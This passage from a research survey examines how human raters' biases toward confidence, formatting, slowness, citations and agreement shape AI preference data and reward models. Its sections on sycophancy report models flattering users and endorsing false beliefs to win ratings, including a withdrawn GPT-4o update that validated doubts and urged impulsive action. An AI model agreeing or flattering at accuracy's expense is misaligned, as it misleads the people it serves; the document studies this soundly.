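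The evidence is also mixed on what kind of person relies on confidence. Price and Stone found signs that people who enjoy thinking preferred the overconfident adviser more strongly than others did. But *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation allowed high certainty. A preference for confident answers is therefore weak evidence that a rater was lazy.

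### Whether raters find out

People can find a confident adviser less credible than an unsure one once they learn that the adviser was wrong. In another experiment, Sah and colleagues showed participants the correct weight after each of the first five photographs. Participants later rated the credibility of inaccurate advisers at 2.23 out of 5 if the advisers had been confident and 2.84 if they had been unsure. In a follow-up experiment without feedback, participants found confident advisers more credible and persuasive, and the advisers' accuracy made no difference.

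*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with AI advice. Students discussed five reasoning questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for a wrong one with others. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

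In the version that randomly assigned students to get feedback or not, the fifth question was one the student had confidently answered correctly. Among students who learned the right answer after each conversation, the model talked 67% out of their correct answer if the model had been right earlier, and 21% if it had been wrong. Among students who got no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance.

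The model could also give arguments in these conversations, so they tested more than tone. A bare message stating that a particular answer was correct persuaded 17% of students, while a conversation persuaded 42%. An assertive claim evidently persuades more people when it comes with reasons, even bad ones.

Knowledge can partly substitute for feedback. In the first two experiments, students began with questions they had answered very confidently. When the model disagreed with them on the first question, it persuaded 84% if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On the final questions, which students had been least sure about, the model was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong.

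Jones and colleagues expect quick feedback to be rare outside the laboratory. People mostly ask a model about things they don't know, and the consequences of bad advice may come late, have several possible causes or never become clear. A chatbot user who votes for a confident but wrong answer may discover the error a week later, after the vote has become training data.

Paid raters may get other kinds of feedback. Hosking and colleagues included answers to the wrong request as an attention check, and the crowdworkers rated these lower more than 97% of the time. InstructGPT's developers chose contractors partly by how closely their rankings matched the developers' own. A rater who regularly believed confident falsehoods could still do well on both tests if the developers' rankings had the same weakness.

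The raters for HelpSteer3-Preference could get feedback by searching the web, if they were willing to spend the time. Their position was much like that of the participants who could give up a lottery ticket for feedback, and who did so least often when the adviser sounded sure.

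## What formatting and other signs of effort tell a rater

Unlike a confident tone, formatting can make an answer easier to read, so raters may have good reason to prefer bullet points, headings and bold text. Links and a long wait for an answer also suggest effort, but a link helps a rater check the answer only if the rater opens it.

### How much formatting adds

Style control, LMSYS's regression on Chatbot Arena votes, can treat formatting in the same way as length, by counting the lists, headers and bold passages in each answer. In April 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emojis and tone. They had a language model sort the tone of each chatbot's answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive. These are some of the coefficients:

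| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | LMSYS, 2024, without length | Chen and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | – | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | – | – | 0.029 |
| Neutral tone | – | – | −0.026 |

If one unit is one standard deviation, an answer that is one unit ahead in lists wins 50.8% of the time between equally strong models. One that is one unit ahead in lists, headers and bold text together wins 51.8% of the time, and one that is one unit longer wins 56.2%.

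Formatting looks more important when the regression ignores length, because heavily formatted answers also tend to be longer. The coefficient for lists then includes some of the effect of length, and rises from 0.031 to 0.111. This increase is roughly the coefficient for length, 0.249, multiplied by the extra length that comes with one more unit of lists, which implies about 0.32 units of extra length. Most of the apparent preference for lists in 2024 may therefore have been a preference for longer answers, or for what the extra words contained.

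Even small effects can move models that are close together in a ranking. When LMSYS controlled for length alone, Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th, and when it also controlled for formatting, the model rose to 10th. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 8th with the length control and to 11th with both.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counted the formats used in nearly 50,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. Lists appeared in 38.8% of the answers that voters preferred and 31.7% of those they rejected. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of rejected ones.

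These percentages include pairs in which both answers had a list, and those pairs can't show whether people like lists. If the two models used lists independently, the answer with a list won about 58% of the pairs in which only one had a list. The same calculation gives 63% for bold text. The true figures are probably higher, because two models often format answers to the same request alike, so the same gap comes from fewer pairs. But the preferred answers were also 32 words longer on average, and these counts don't adjust for length or model strength.

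Voters showed little preference for emojis or links. Emojis appeared in 0.73% of preferred answers and 0.62% of rejected ones, a difference of about 55 answers. For links, the difference was about 60. Chance could produce gaps close to this size, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people don't share GPT-4's preference for either feature. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues' coefficient for emojis is almost zero.

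Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time in the raw votes, but the regression coefficients for tone are small, so other differences between the answers probably explain much of that lead. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect this comes from requests such as "Roast me", where the user asks for an insult and marks down a model that declines.

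Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, publishes its rankings for text, images, search and documents both with and without style control. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, reports that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), style affected votes on search answers differently, so the search ranking went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default in August 2025.

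In May 2026 Arena also began correcting for a tendency to choose the answer on the left, which it had found in comparisons that interrupt an ordinary chat. If chance decides which model appears on the left, that preference can't be a judgement of quality, whereas a preference for formatting is harder to interpret.

### Easier to read or only tidier

Formatting can save a rater work. Someone who asks which of five visas allows paid work can find the right row of a table without studying the other four. But formatting can also make an answer look better organised than it is, as when three bullet points repeat one idea but look like three. The rater may choose the formatted answer in either case, so neither Arena's coefficients nor Zhang and colleagues' counts can show whether the formatting helped the rater or misled them.

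A better test compares two versions of an answer that differ only in formatting. Zhang and colleagues made 200 such pairs for each format, for example by removing the lists and leaving everything else unchanged. But they gave these pairs to language models, not people. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, with ties counted as half. Even with human raters, the test would show only that formatting changes choices, not why.

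To find out why, researchers could plant errors in both versions, as Park and colleagues did when they varied tone. If formatting makes an answer easier to check, people should find more of the errors in the formatted version. If it only makes a good impression, they should find no more errors there but still rate it higher. Researchers could also put bullets and bold text in arbitrary places, where they would make the answer look organised without helping anyone find anything.

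*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) comes closer to this question, though it covers length and grammar rather than lists. Evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring each aspect of an answer separately improved the ratings from LLM judges, especially on accuracy, but did not significantly improve those from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers seem more likely to have missed the factual errors than to have noticed them and cared more about polish. If they had noticed them, their separate scores for accuracy should have reflected the errors.

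Readability may also matter. In Scale AI's Showdown, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently format their answers in Markdown, the markup that the chat application turns into headings, lists and bold text, and they tended to rank lower. When Scale AI controlled for formatting alone, o3 rose from 9th to 5th, but it returned to 9th when the regression also included length and loading time. Some voters were presumably comparing a plain block of text with a neatly formatted answer, and the plain text may actually have been harder to use.

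### Waiting as a sign of effort

Showdown displays both answers as the models write them, so users can see which model is slower. Users prefer slower answers, and Scale AI suspects this is because they take the wait as a sign of thought. If so, they are using what Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt (2004) called the effort heuristic. In their experiments, people rated a poem, a painting or a suit of armour more highly when they believed it had taken longer to make. People relied on effort more when quality was hard to judge, as it often is for raters.

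The psychologists could show everyone the same object and change only how long it had supposedly taken to make. In Showdown, the slower answer differed from the faster one in more than speed, so the result could be due to a difference that was not measured, a possibility Scale AI acknowledges.

Question difficulty is one possible explanation. As with length, if a model spends longest on the questions where extra work improves its answers most, its slow answers will win more often than its overall score predicts, even if users ignore the wait.

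Scale AI's comparison of Claude models fits this explanation. Versions with extended thinking, which work through a problem before answering, beat the ordinary versions on harder questions but had little advantage on easier ones. If the wait itself impressed people, the thinking versions should have done better on easy questions too, unless the delay annoyed users there.

The choice between these explanations affects the ranking. Controlling for loading time moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd to 7th, and the version without it from 2nd to 4th. This adjustment removes a bias if users were rewarding the delay, but it penalises the model for doing useful work if they were rewarding better answers to hard questions. Showing people the same answers with random delays would help show which explanation is right.

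### Citations that do not support the claim

Citations are easier to study than bullet points because one can check whether a citation supports its claim. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from visitors to a separate section of Chatbot Arena between March and May 2025. The visitors voted on answers from models that could search the web, and they tended to prefer answers with more citations. The coefficient was 0.209, which means that between equally strong models, an answer with one unit more citations wins about 55% of the time.

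To test whether citation quality mattered, Miroyan and colleagues used language models to split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims and compare each claim with the web page it cited. They labelled each page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it, and added the number of each type to the regression. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

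The simplest explanation is that many voters never opened the links, like the Anthropic crowdworkers who preferred answers with dead web addresses. But this is inferred from votes rather than records of clicks.

As a rough calculation, assume that voters who skip the links value all citations equally, while voters who open them value a supporting citation at 0.285 and an irrelevant one at zero. The gap of 0.012 between the coefficients would then imply that only about 4% of voters opened the links.

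However, the data can't support such a precise estimate. When votes split about evenly, a coefficient based on n votes has a standard error of at least about 2/√n, which is 0.07 for 800 votes. The gap between two such coefficients has a standard error of about 0.1. A true gap of 0.2 would therefore also fit the data, and would mean that about 70% of voters opened the links. The data are weak evidence that irrelevant citations help as much as good ones, but much stronger evidence that they go with more votes, because their coefficient is nearly four standard errors above zero.

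A voter who opened a link might still have missed that the source didn't support the claim unless they read closely. Some of the irrelevant citations led to sources on a related topic, and some of the claims went only slightly beyond what the source said. An answer with more citations may also contain more information, and voters may have liked it for that.

Voters seemed to distinguish between kinds of source. They favoured answers that cited technical sites, community blogs and social media, while citing Wikipedia counted slightly against an answer, with a coefficient of −0.071. They didn't need to open the links to tell sources apart. In one case, a model that relied on Wikipedia for a question about sports news lost to one that cited a news outlet and had more recent information, a difference visible in the answers themselves.

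Users also cared less about length when they wanted to look up a fact. The coefficient for length was 0.156 for these questions, compared with 0.334 over all the votes. Users who simply rewarded every sign of effort would have no reason to make this distinction.

Miroyan and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in the ordinary section of Chatbot Arena, hiding the search version's citations from voters. The search version won 143 comparisons, lost 156 and tied 245. But it won significantly more often than it lost when people wanted to look up a fact, where search should help most. Voters can evidently recognise some of what search adds to an answer without seeing its sources, so part of their preference for answers with many citations may be a preference for the information in those answers.

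## When raters reward agreement with themselves

Whether an answer agrees with its reader depends on what the reader believes, while its words and bullet points can be counted without knowing who will read it. An answer that calls brown sugar healthier than white sugar will look right to a rater who believes this and wrong to one who doesn't. A preference for agreement can therefore reveal what raters believe as well as how carefully they read. A model can benefit from this preference only by adapting its answers to the person it is talking to.

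Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The rater who judges the answers may be the user who wrote the request, as on Chatbot Arena, or a stranger, as when a data firm pays people to compare answers to other people's requests. In the second case, an answer can agree with the user and contradict the rater. Most studies measure agreement with the user, whose belief appears in the text.

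### Agreement in Anthropic's preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of raters' choices on unseen pairs, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

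Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, although an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that agreed with the user and was otherwise equal won at most about 56% of the time.

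Some of this preference is legitimate. The feature covered users' preferences as well as their beliefs, so a vegetarian recipe for someone who had asked for one would count as agreement. Length may also explain part of it, because the regression didn't include word count and *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that length and sycophancy are linked in models' answers. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the requests themselves, so the data can't show whether they liked agreement with users in general or only with themselves.

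Sharma and colleagues next tested raters who were not the user. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and had a model write one paragraph supporting each misconception and one correcting it. They generated 4,096 versions of each supporting paragraph and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, which gave it an advantage. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without looking anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that Claude 2 rated more plausible.

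The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It scored the supporting paragraph above the correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction was a single line such as "I don't think that's right", it did so 95% of the time, but much of that increase may come from the paragraph's greater length and detail.

### From a slight preference to frequent agreement

Training can turn a slight preference of 56% into a much larger change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this happens with users who state a false belief. The paper divides possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. If the endorsing answers have a higher average reward score, even a little training on that reward makes endorsement more common.

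The size of the change depends on β, the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model. Suppose β is 0.1 and every answer that endorses the rater's false belief scores 0.24 higher than every answer that corrects it, the gap that a 56% preference implies in the Bradley–Terry model. Full optimisation then multiplies the odds of endorsement by e^(0.24/0.1), or about 11. A model that endorsed the belief 20% of the time, at odds of 1 to 4, would come to endorse it at odds of 11 to 4, or 73% of the time. A model accurate enough on the subject to endorse it only 0.1% of the time would reach about 1.1%.

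Raters can also favour agreement in most pairs and still produce a reward model that favours correction. The result depends on the average log-odds of raters choosing agreement, so a few falsehoods that nearly every rater recognises can outweigh many that raters mildly prefer. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs and 5% of the time in a tenth, the average is (9 × 0.20 − 2.94)/10, or about −0.11, so the model favours correction.

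Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model. They scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several answers produced more agreement as the number of answers grew, while on the others it produced less. The same reward model can therefore make a policy more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others.

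Studies disagree about whether preference training makes models more sycophantic overall. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to a common measure, the share of answers a model changes when a user contradicts them. That share depends on both how much the user's claim sways the model and how firmly the model held its original answer. Later training stages mostly change how firmly models hold their answers, so a model that changes its answers more often is not necessarily more swayed by users' claims.

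### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the withdrawn version as "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

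OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

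A user who gives a thumbs-up is rating a single answer about their own belief or plan. If the answer enthusiastically supports a bad plan, the user doesn't see the criticism that another answer might have offered, whereas a preference pair can show both.

A small number of users tried the update before its release and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. By Sunday 27 April, it had changed its mind because of early usage and feedback. It changed the model's system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

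OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how much the thumbs-up data contributed, so we can't tell from this episode how strongly users' ratings favoured agreement. The episode does show that a fault can go unnoticed in a short trial where users like the model, then become clear within days of a full release.

### How users rate agreeable answers

People tend to rate a model more highly when it takes their side in a personal conflict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that did or did not affirm what they had done. In the others, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. Participants rated affirming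 replies as better and trusted their source more. Affirming replies also made them more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

The difference in rated quality was modest. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues reported a difference of 9%, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale, in both the live conversations and one of the imagined conflicts.

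More agreement does not always increase approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared an ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with three other versions, one told to put accuracy first, one to agree gently and one to agree strongly. The ordinary version already sided with users' stated views 72–80% of the time. When 200 people discussed policy questions with the models, they rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 for the version that put accuracy first and 4.41 for the ordinary one. Neither of the more agreeable versions scored significantly higher than the ordinary one.

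In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants found a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. The 1,500 participants faced decisions such as how to invest money, and said which way they were leaning before some of them consulted a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. The difference was 59 points for the version instructed to be more sycophantic.

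Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want. If so, a reward model that gives a fixed bonus for agreement misrepresents users' preferences, because it keeps rewarding more agreement after they have had enough.

### Flattery, belief or politeness

Raters may prefer agreement because they enjoy hearing that they are right. They may also judge truth by their own beliefs, so an answer that shares them looks correct. Or they may expect a good assistant to be polite and not contradict people.

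Even a careful, modest rater can have good reason to favor answers that match their own beliefs. Suppose a rater is 80% sure of a claim and can't check it. One answer confirms the claim and the other denies it. If both come from the same model and argue equally well, the rater remains 80% sure, so the confirming answer is the better choice. If beliefs held with that confidence are true 80% of the time, choosing the confirming answer rewards the correct answer in 80 of 100 pairs and a false one in the other 20.

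A rater who rewards agreement may not notice sycophancy. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' research considered sycophantic and non-sycophantic models equally objective (Stanford, 2026), which suggests that they did not simply recognise the flattery and enjoy it. But if they had judged only by their own beliefs, they might have found the model that disagreed with them less objective.

Agreement can also strengthen the belief that the rater uses to judge answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a rule about numbers. Of those shown random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, nearly five times the share among those who used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot behaved like one instructed to confirm the user's guess. A rater who becomes surer of a false belief this way is more likely to reject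 the next correction.

The explanations make different predictions when the rater has no opinion, or judges someone else's conversation:

| Explanation | Rater has no opinion | Rater judges someone else's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure at being flattered | Praise still helps, but agreement adds little | Little or no preference for agreement |
| Own belief as the test of truth | Other cues decide, such as length or tone | Prefers the answer that matches the rater's belief, whatever the user thinks |
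| Politeness | Prefers answers that don't contradict the user | Prefers answers that don't contradict the user |

A rater without an opinion may not stay neutral. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues cite decades of research in which people without a settled view formed one on the spot from cues in the context. The user's stated belief is one such cue. A rater who adopts that belief and then prefers the answer that agrees with it would appear to be following a politeness norm.

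The best evidence on how people rate other people's conversations comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which compared answers that differed mainly in how much they flattered and agreed with the user. People chose the sycophantic answer about 50% of the time, while LLM judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with LLM judges may therefore reward agreement that the people did not.

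The raters had not voiced the opinions in these requests, such as that modern art is lazy, so if they rewarded agreement only because they enjoyed being flattered, the figure should be near 50%. It should also be near 50% if raters judged by their own beliefs and about half of them shared each opinion. A strong politeness norm should have pushed the figure higher, although some of the flattery was excessive enough to seem insincere. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the result doesn't rule out a preference as small as the 56% in Anthropic's data.

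Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers also judged a stranger's misconceptions and mostly preferred the correction, which is further evidence against a strong politeness norm. They preferred it less often when the misconception was plausible. People are more likely to hold plausible misconceptions themselves, so the crowdworkers may have relied on their own beliefs. But some may have had no view and been persuaded by the paragraph supporting the misconception.

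Politeness may matter more to raters when they are the ones being contradicted. In Naveed and Fain's study, the accuracy-first version scored 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one on respect and 0.52 points lower on trust. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and they can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of tone.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters who write their own requests produce more sycophantic reward models than independent raters do, because an independent rater is less likely to share the user's misconception. They have not tested this, and the same result would occur if raters enjoyed being flattered. A more informative experiment would record raters' opinions, then show them strangers' conversations. If raters judge by their own beliefs, only those who share the user's opinion should favour the answer that agrees with the user. If they reward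 politeness, they should favour that answer whether or not they share the opinion. If they only enjoy being flattered themselves, neither group should favour it, since it flatters someone else.

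## What raters read, how long they take and what they know

Most explanations of rater bias are guesses about how raters reached their choices, based on the choices themselves. Some researchers have studied the process more directly by tracking which words raters read, recording how long they took, comparing them with experts and asking them for the same judgement twice.

### Which words raters read

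To see how raters read, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text on the screen except where the rater moved the mouse. The mouse's position showed roughly which words the rater was reading. The researchers recruited 300 people online and paid each $3 to compare ten pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

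On average, participants paused for at least 0.16 seconds on 55% of the words in the answers. Readers take in words such as "a" and "the" almost without stopping, so the position of the skipped words is more informative than their number. Participants rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more as it went on, especially in the answer they rejected. De Langis and colleagues report an average of 21.7 skipped words in rejected answers and 15.6 in chosen ones. These figures can't include every word that participants didn't pause over, since 45% of an average answer is about 60 words, but the difference between the two averages is very unlikely to be due to chance.

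People therefore often seem to make up their minds partway through. If so, the end of a long answer can make the answer look thorough even when nobody reads that part closely, and a mistake there may not lower the rating. But stopping early can also be sensible, for example when an answer has already recommended the wrong medicine.

Close attention didn't guarantee a sensible choice either. One user asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other, longer answer went from mayonnaise in patties to mayonnaise as a weapon. A participant lingered on the remark about the weapon and then chose that answer.

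In 54% of the comparisons, participants went back to something they had already read. In 38% they returned to the answer they ended up choosing, and in 25% to the other answer. De Langis and colleagues think people were confirming their choice before submitting it. Looking at an answer again may also have made people like it more, and the recordings can't show whether the preference or the second look came first.

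Participants agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Skimming did not explain the disagreement, since participants who agreed with each other paused on 58% of the words and those who disagreed paused on 57%. Those who disagreed read slightly more slowly and were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers, as people do when the options seem close.

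Skimming may still do harm that measuring agreement won't detect, because two raters who both skip a false last sentence will agree. Researchers could test this by planting errors at the start of some answers and the end of others, then checking whether the late errors affect raters' choices less.

Using the mouse may have changed how people read. In a pilot survey of 68 participants, seven complained about it, mainly because it slowed them down, while others enjoyed it or felt it helped them concentrate. The answers were also short, averaging about 136 words, because de Langis and colleagues had excluded the longest tenth of the items. Raters may skip more of the much longer answers that chatbots often write now.

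People who vote while using a chatbot have even less reason to read everything. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully before voting. It doesn't measure this, but votes in Search Arena for answers with irrelevant citations also suggest that some users don't read carefully.

### How long a comparison takes

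Raters often spend only about a minute on a comparison. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged 100 items from each of two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. A judgement took 57 seconds on average, and explaining it aloud afterwards took about five minutes. The 57-second average excludes pauses longer than 30 seconds, though raters may have been reading during some of them.

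Raters who take longer aren't always thinking harder. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), raters took 79 seconds per comparison when they read the answers and 136 seconds when they listened to recordings of them, because they had to wait for the recordings to play. They found the two versions about equally difficult.

Raters doing the same task can also differ greatly in speed. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared pairs of roughly 500-word stories and rated them on six qualities. The slowest rater's median time was 418 seconds per pair, and the fastest rater's was 108 seconds. To read 1,000 words in 108 seconds, a rater would have to read more than 550 words a minute, about twice a normal speed, and would have no time left for the ratings. The paper cites the raters' steady pace as evidence that nobody rushed, but a rater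 who skimmed every story would also keep a steady pace.

Employers can also limit how long raters take. In 2023 Bloomberg reported on contractors who rated answers from Google's chatbot Bard. According to OSnews, documents that Bloomberg had seen set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* adds that some guidelines told raters to rely on what they already knew or on a quick web search, and included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one training example, raters had to judge Bard's advice on the dose of a blood pressure drug.

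A rater who let a wrong dose pass under these rules was doing the job as described. The reports are from 2023, so conditions may have changed.

Low pay may add to the pressure. AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, a non-profit, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and found that 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. This worry could make raters hurry, or make them more careful for fear of losing the work.

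### What haste does to a preference

The drift-diffusion model does not predict that hurried raters will rely more on length without an extra assumption. Psychologists use this standard model of decision-making to explain both what people choose and how long they take, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) applies it to raters.

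In this model, a rater keeps a running total of evidence that starts at zero. The total drifts by v per unit of time on average, plus random noise. The drift v is positive if answer A seems better and negative if B does. The rater picks A when the total reaches a threshold a, and picks B when it reaches −a. A patient rater has a high threshold and a hurried rater has a low one. The probability of picking A is

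P = σ(2av)

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. To see where this comes from, call the running total W and consider the quantity e^(−2vW). It starts at 1, and its average stays at 1 because the effects of the drift and of the noise (with variance 1 per unit of time) cancel exactly. When the rater stops, it equals e^(−2av) if the choice was A and e^(2av) if the choice was B. So

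P × e^(−2av) + (1 − P) × e^(2av) = 1

and solving for P gives σ(2av).

The result is the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of 2av. If v is 0.55, a rater with a threshold a of 1 picks A 75% of the time. If a deadline makes the rater halve the threshold, that falls to 63%, and the average time to decide, (a/v) × tanh(av), falls by almost three quarters.

Now suppose A is short and correct, while B is long and wrong. Correctness adds 0.80 to the drift and length subtracts 0.25, so the drift is 0.55. Halving the threshold halves both effects on the log-odds, from 1.6 to 0.8 for correctness and from 0.5 to 0.25 for length. The correct answer still wins 63% of the time, and it wins at least half the time however low the threshold gets. Haste alone makes raters' choices more random, but it doesn't make raters care more about length relative to correctness.

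For length to have more influence relative to accuracy when less time is spent, raters have to notice length sooner than mistakes. This is plausible, because anyone can see at a glance which answer is longer but has to read to find a mistake. Suppose the longer of two answers contains a mistake. Its length adds one unit of evidence per second in its favor from the start, and the mistake adds two units per second against it, but only after the rater has read for 30 seconds. After 40 seconds, the long answer is ahead by 40 − 20 = 20 units on average, so a rater who stops then will tend to pick it. The two are level at 60 seconds, and by 90 seconds the correct answer is ahead by 120 − 90 = 30 units, so a rater who stops then will tend to pick the correct one.

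An experiment could test this by giving some raters one minute and others five for the same pairs. If haste only adds randomness, the log-odds for length and accuracy should shrink by the same proportion. If raters notice length sooner than accuracy, the effect of length should shrink less, or even grow. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that varied raters' time like this.

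### What response times could reveal

Choices alone don't show whether a rater strongly prefers an answer or waits for a lot of evidence, because the formula contains only the product of the threshold a and the drift v. A patient rater with a threshold of 1 and a drift of 0.55 picks A 75% of the time. So does a hasty rater with a threshold of 0.5 who sees twice as large a difference between the answers. A reward model would learn the same score difference of 1.1 from both. But the hasty rater decides in a quarter of the time, so response times could be used to distinguish them.

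Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times. Collecting them would take little effort, and some evidence suggests they would help predict people's choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used choices and response times from 42 people who had picked between foods. A model given 16 earlier choices correctly predicted the choices of people outside its training group 63% of the time without response times and 71% with them.

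Response times are harder to interpret when people compare long texts than when they choose food, because much of the time goes into reading. A slow choice may reflect a close decision, a long answer or a slow reader. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within similar groups, such as one rater's own choices, and uses only their order. The response times in its tests were simulated. With them, the method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using 61–83% as much data.

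The mouse-tracking results fit the idea that close comparisons take longer. Participants who disagreed spent 338 milliseconds per word on the answers, compared with 315 for those who agreed. When two answers are nearly tied, the drift is close to zero, so people take longer and split more evenly. A developer would therefore lose many of the close comparisons by discarding every slow judgement as confused, and many of the clearest preferences by discarding every fast one as careless.

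### What experts notice

Extra time helps only if raters know what to look for. *Style Over Substance* compared 377 crowdworkers with 20 people it calls experts, who all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but did not need to know the subject. The experts spent about two minutes on each pair of answers. The answers were about 50 or 100 words long, and some contained planted errors.

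*Style Over Substance* summarises the choices as Elo ratings, which come from chess. They are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. These are some of the ratings:

| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |

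Crowdworkers rated the long answers with major errors above the short correct ones. Experts did the opposite, mainly because they gave correctness much more weight. In these four rows, being correct gained an answer 50 points from crowdworkers and 234 from experts, while being longer gained it an average of 105 points from crowdworkers and 97 from experts.

The crowdworkers gave length about as much weight as the experts did, but gave accuracy only about a fifth as much. If they had only been more rushed, both weights should have been smaller by the same proportion. The difference fits the idea that crowdworkers saw the length at once and either didn't look for the errors or couldn't recognise them. The experts judged only 200 pairs, so their ratings are rough.

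Whether experts have a stronger or weaker length bias depends on the measure. In a count of individual choices, they were the least biased of the judges, perhaps partly because they called many ties. But when raters scored helpfulness separately, long correct answers beat short correct ones by 229 points among experts and 62 among crowdworkers. The definition of helpfulness included depth, so the experts may simply have applied that definition more consistently.

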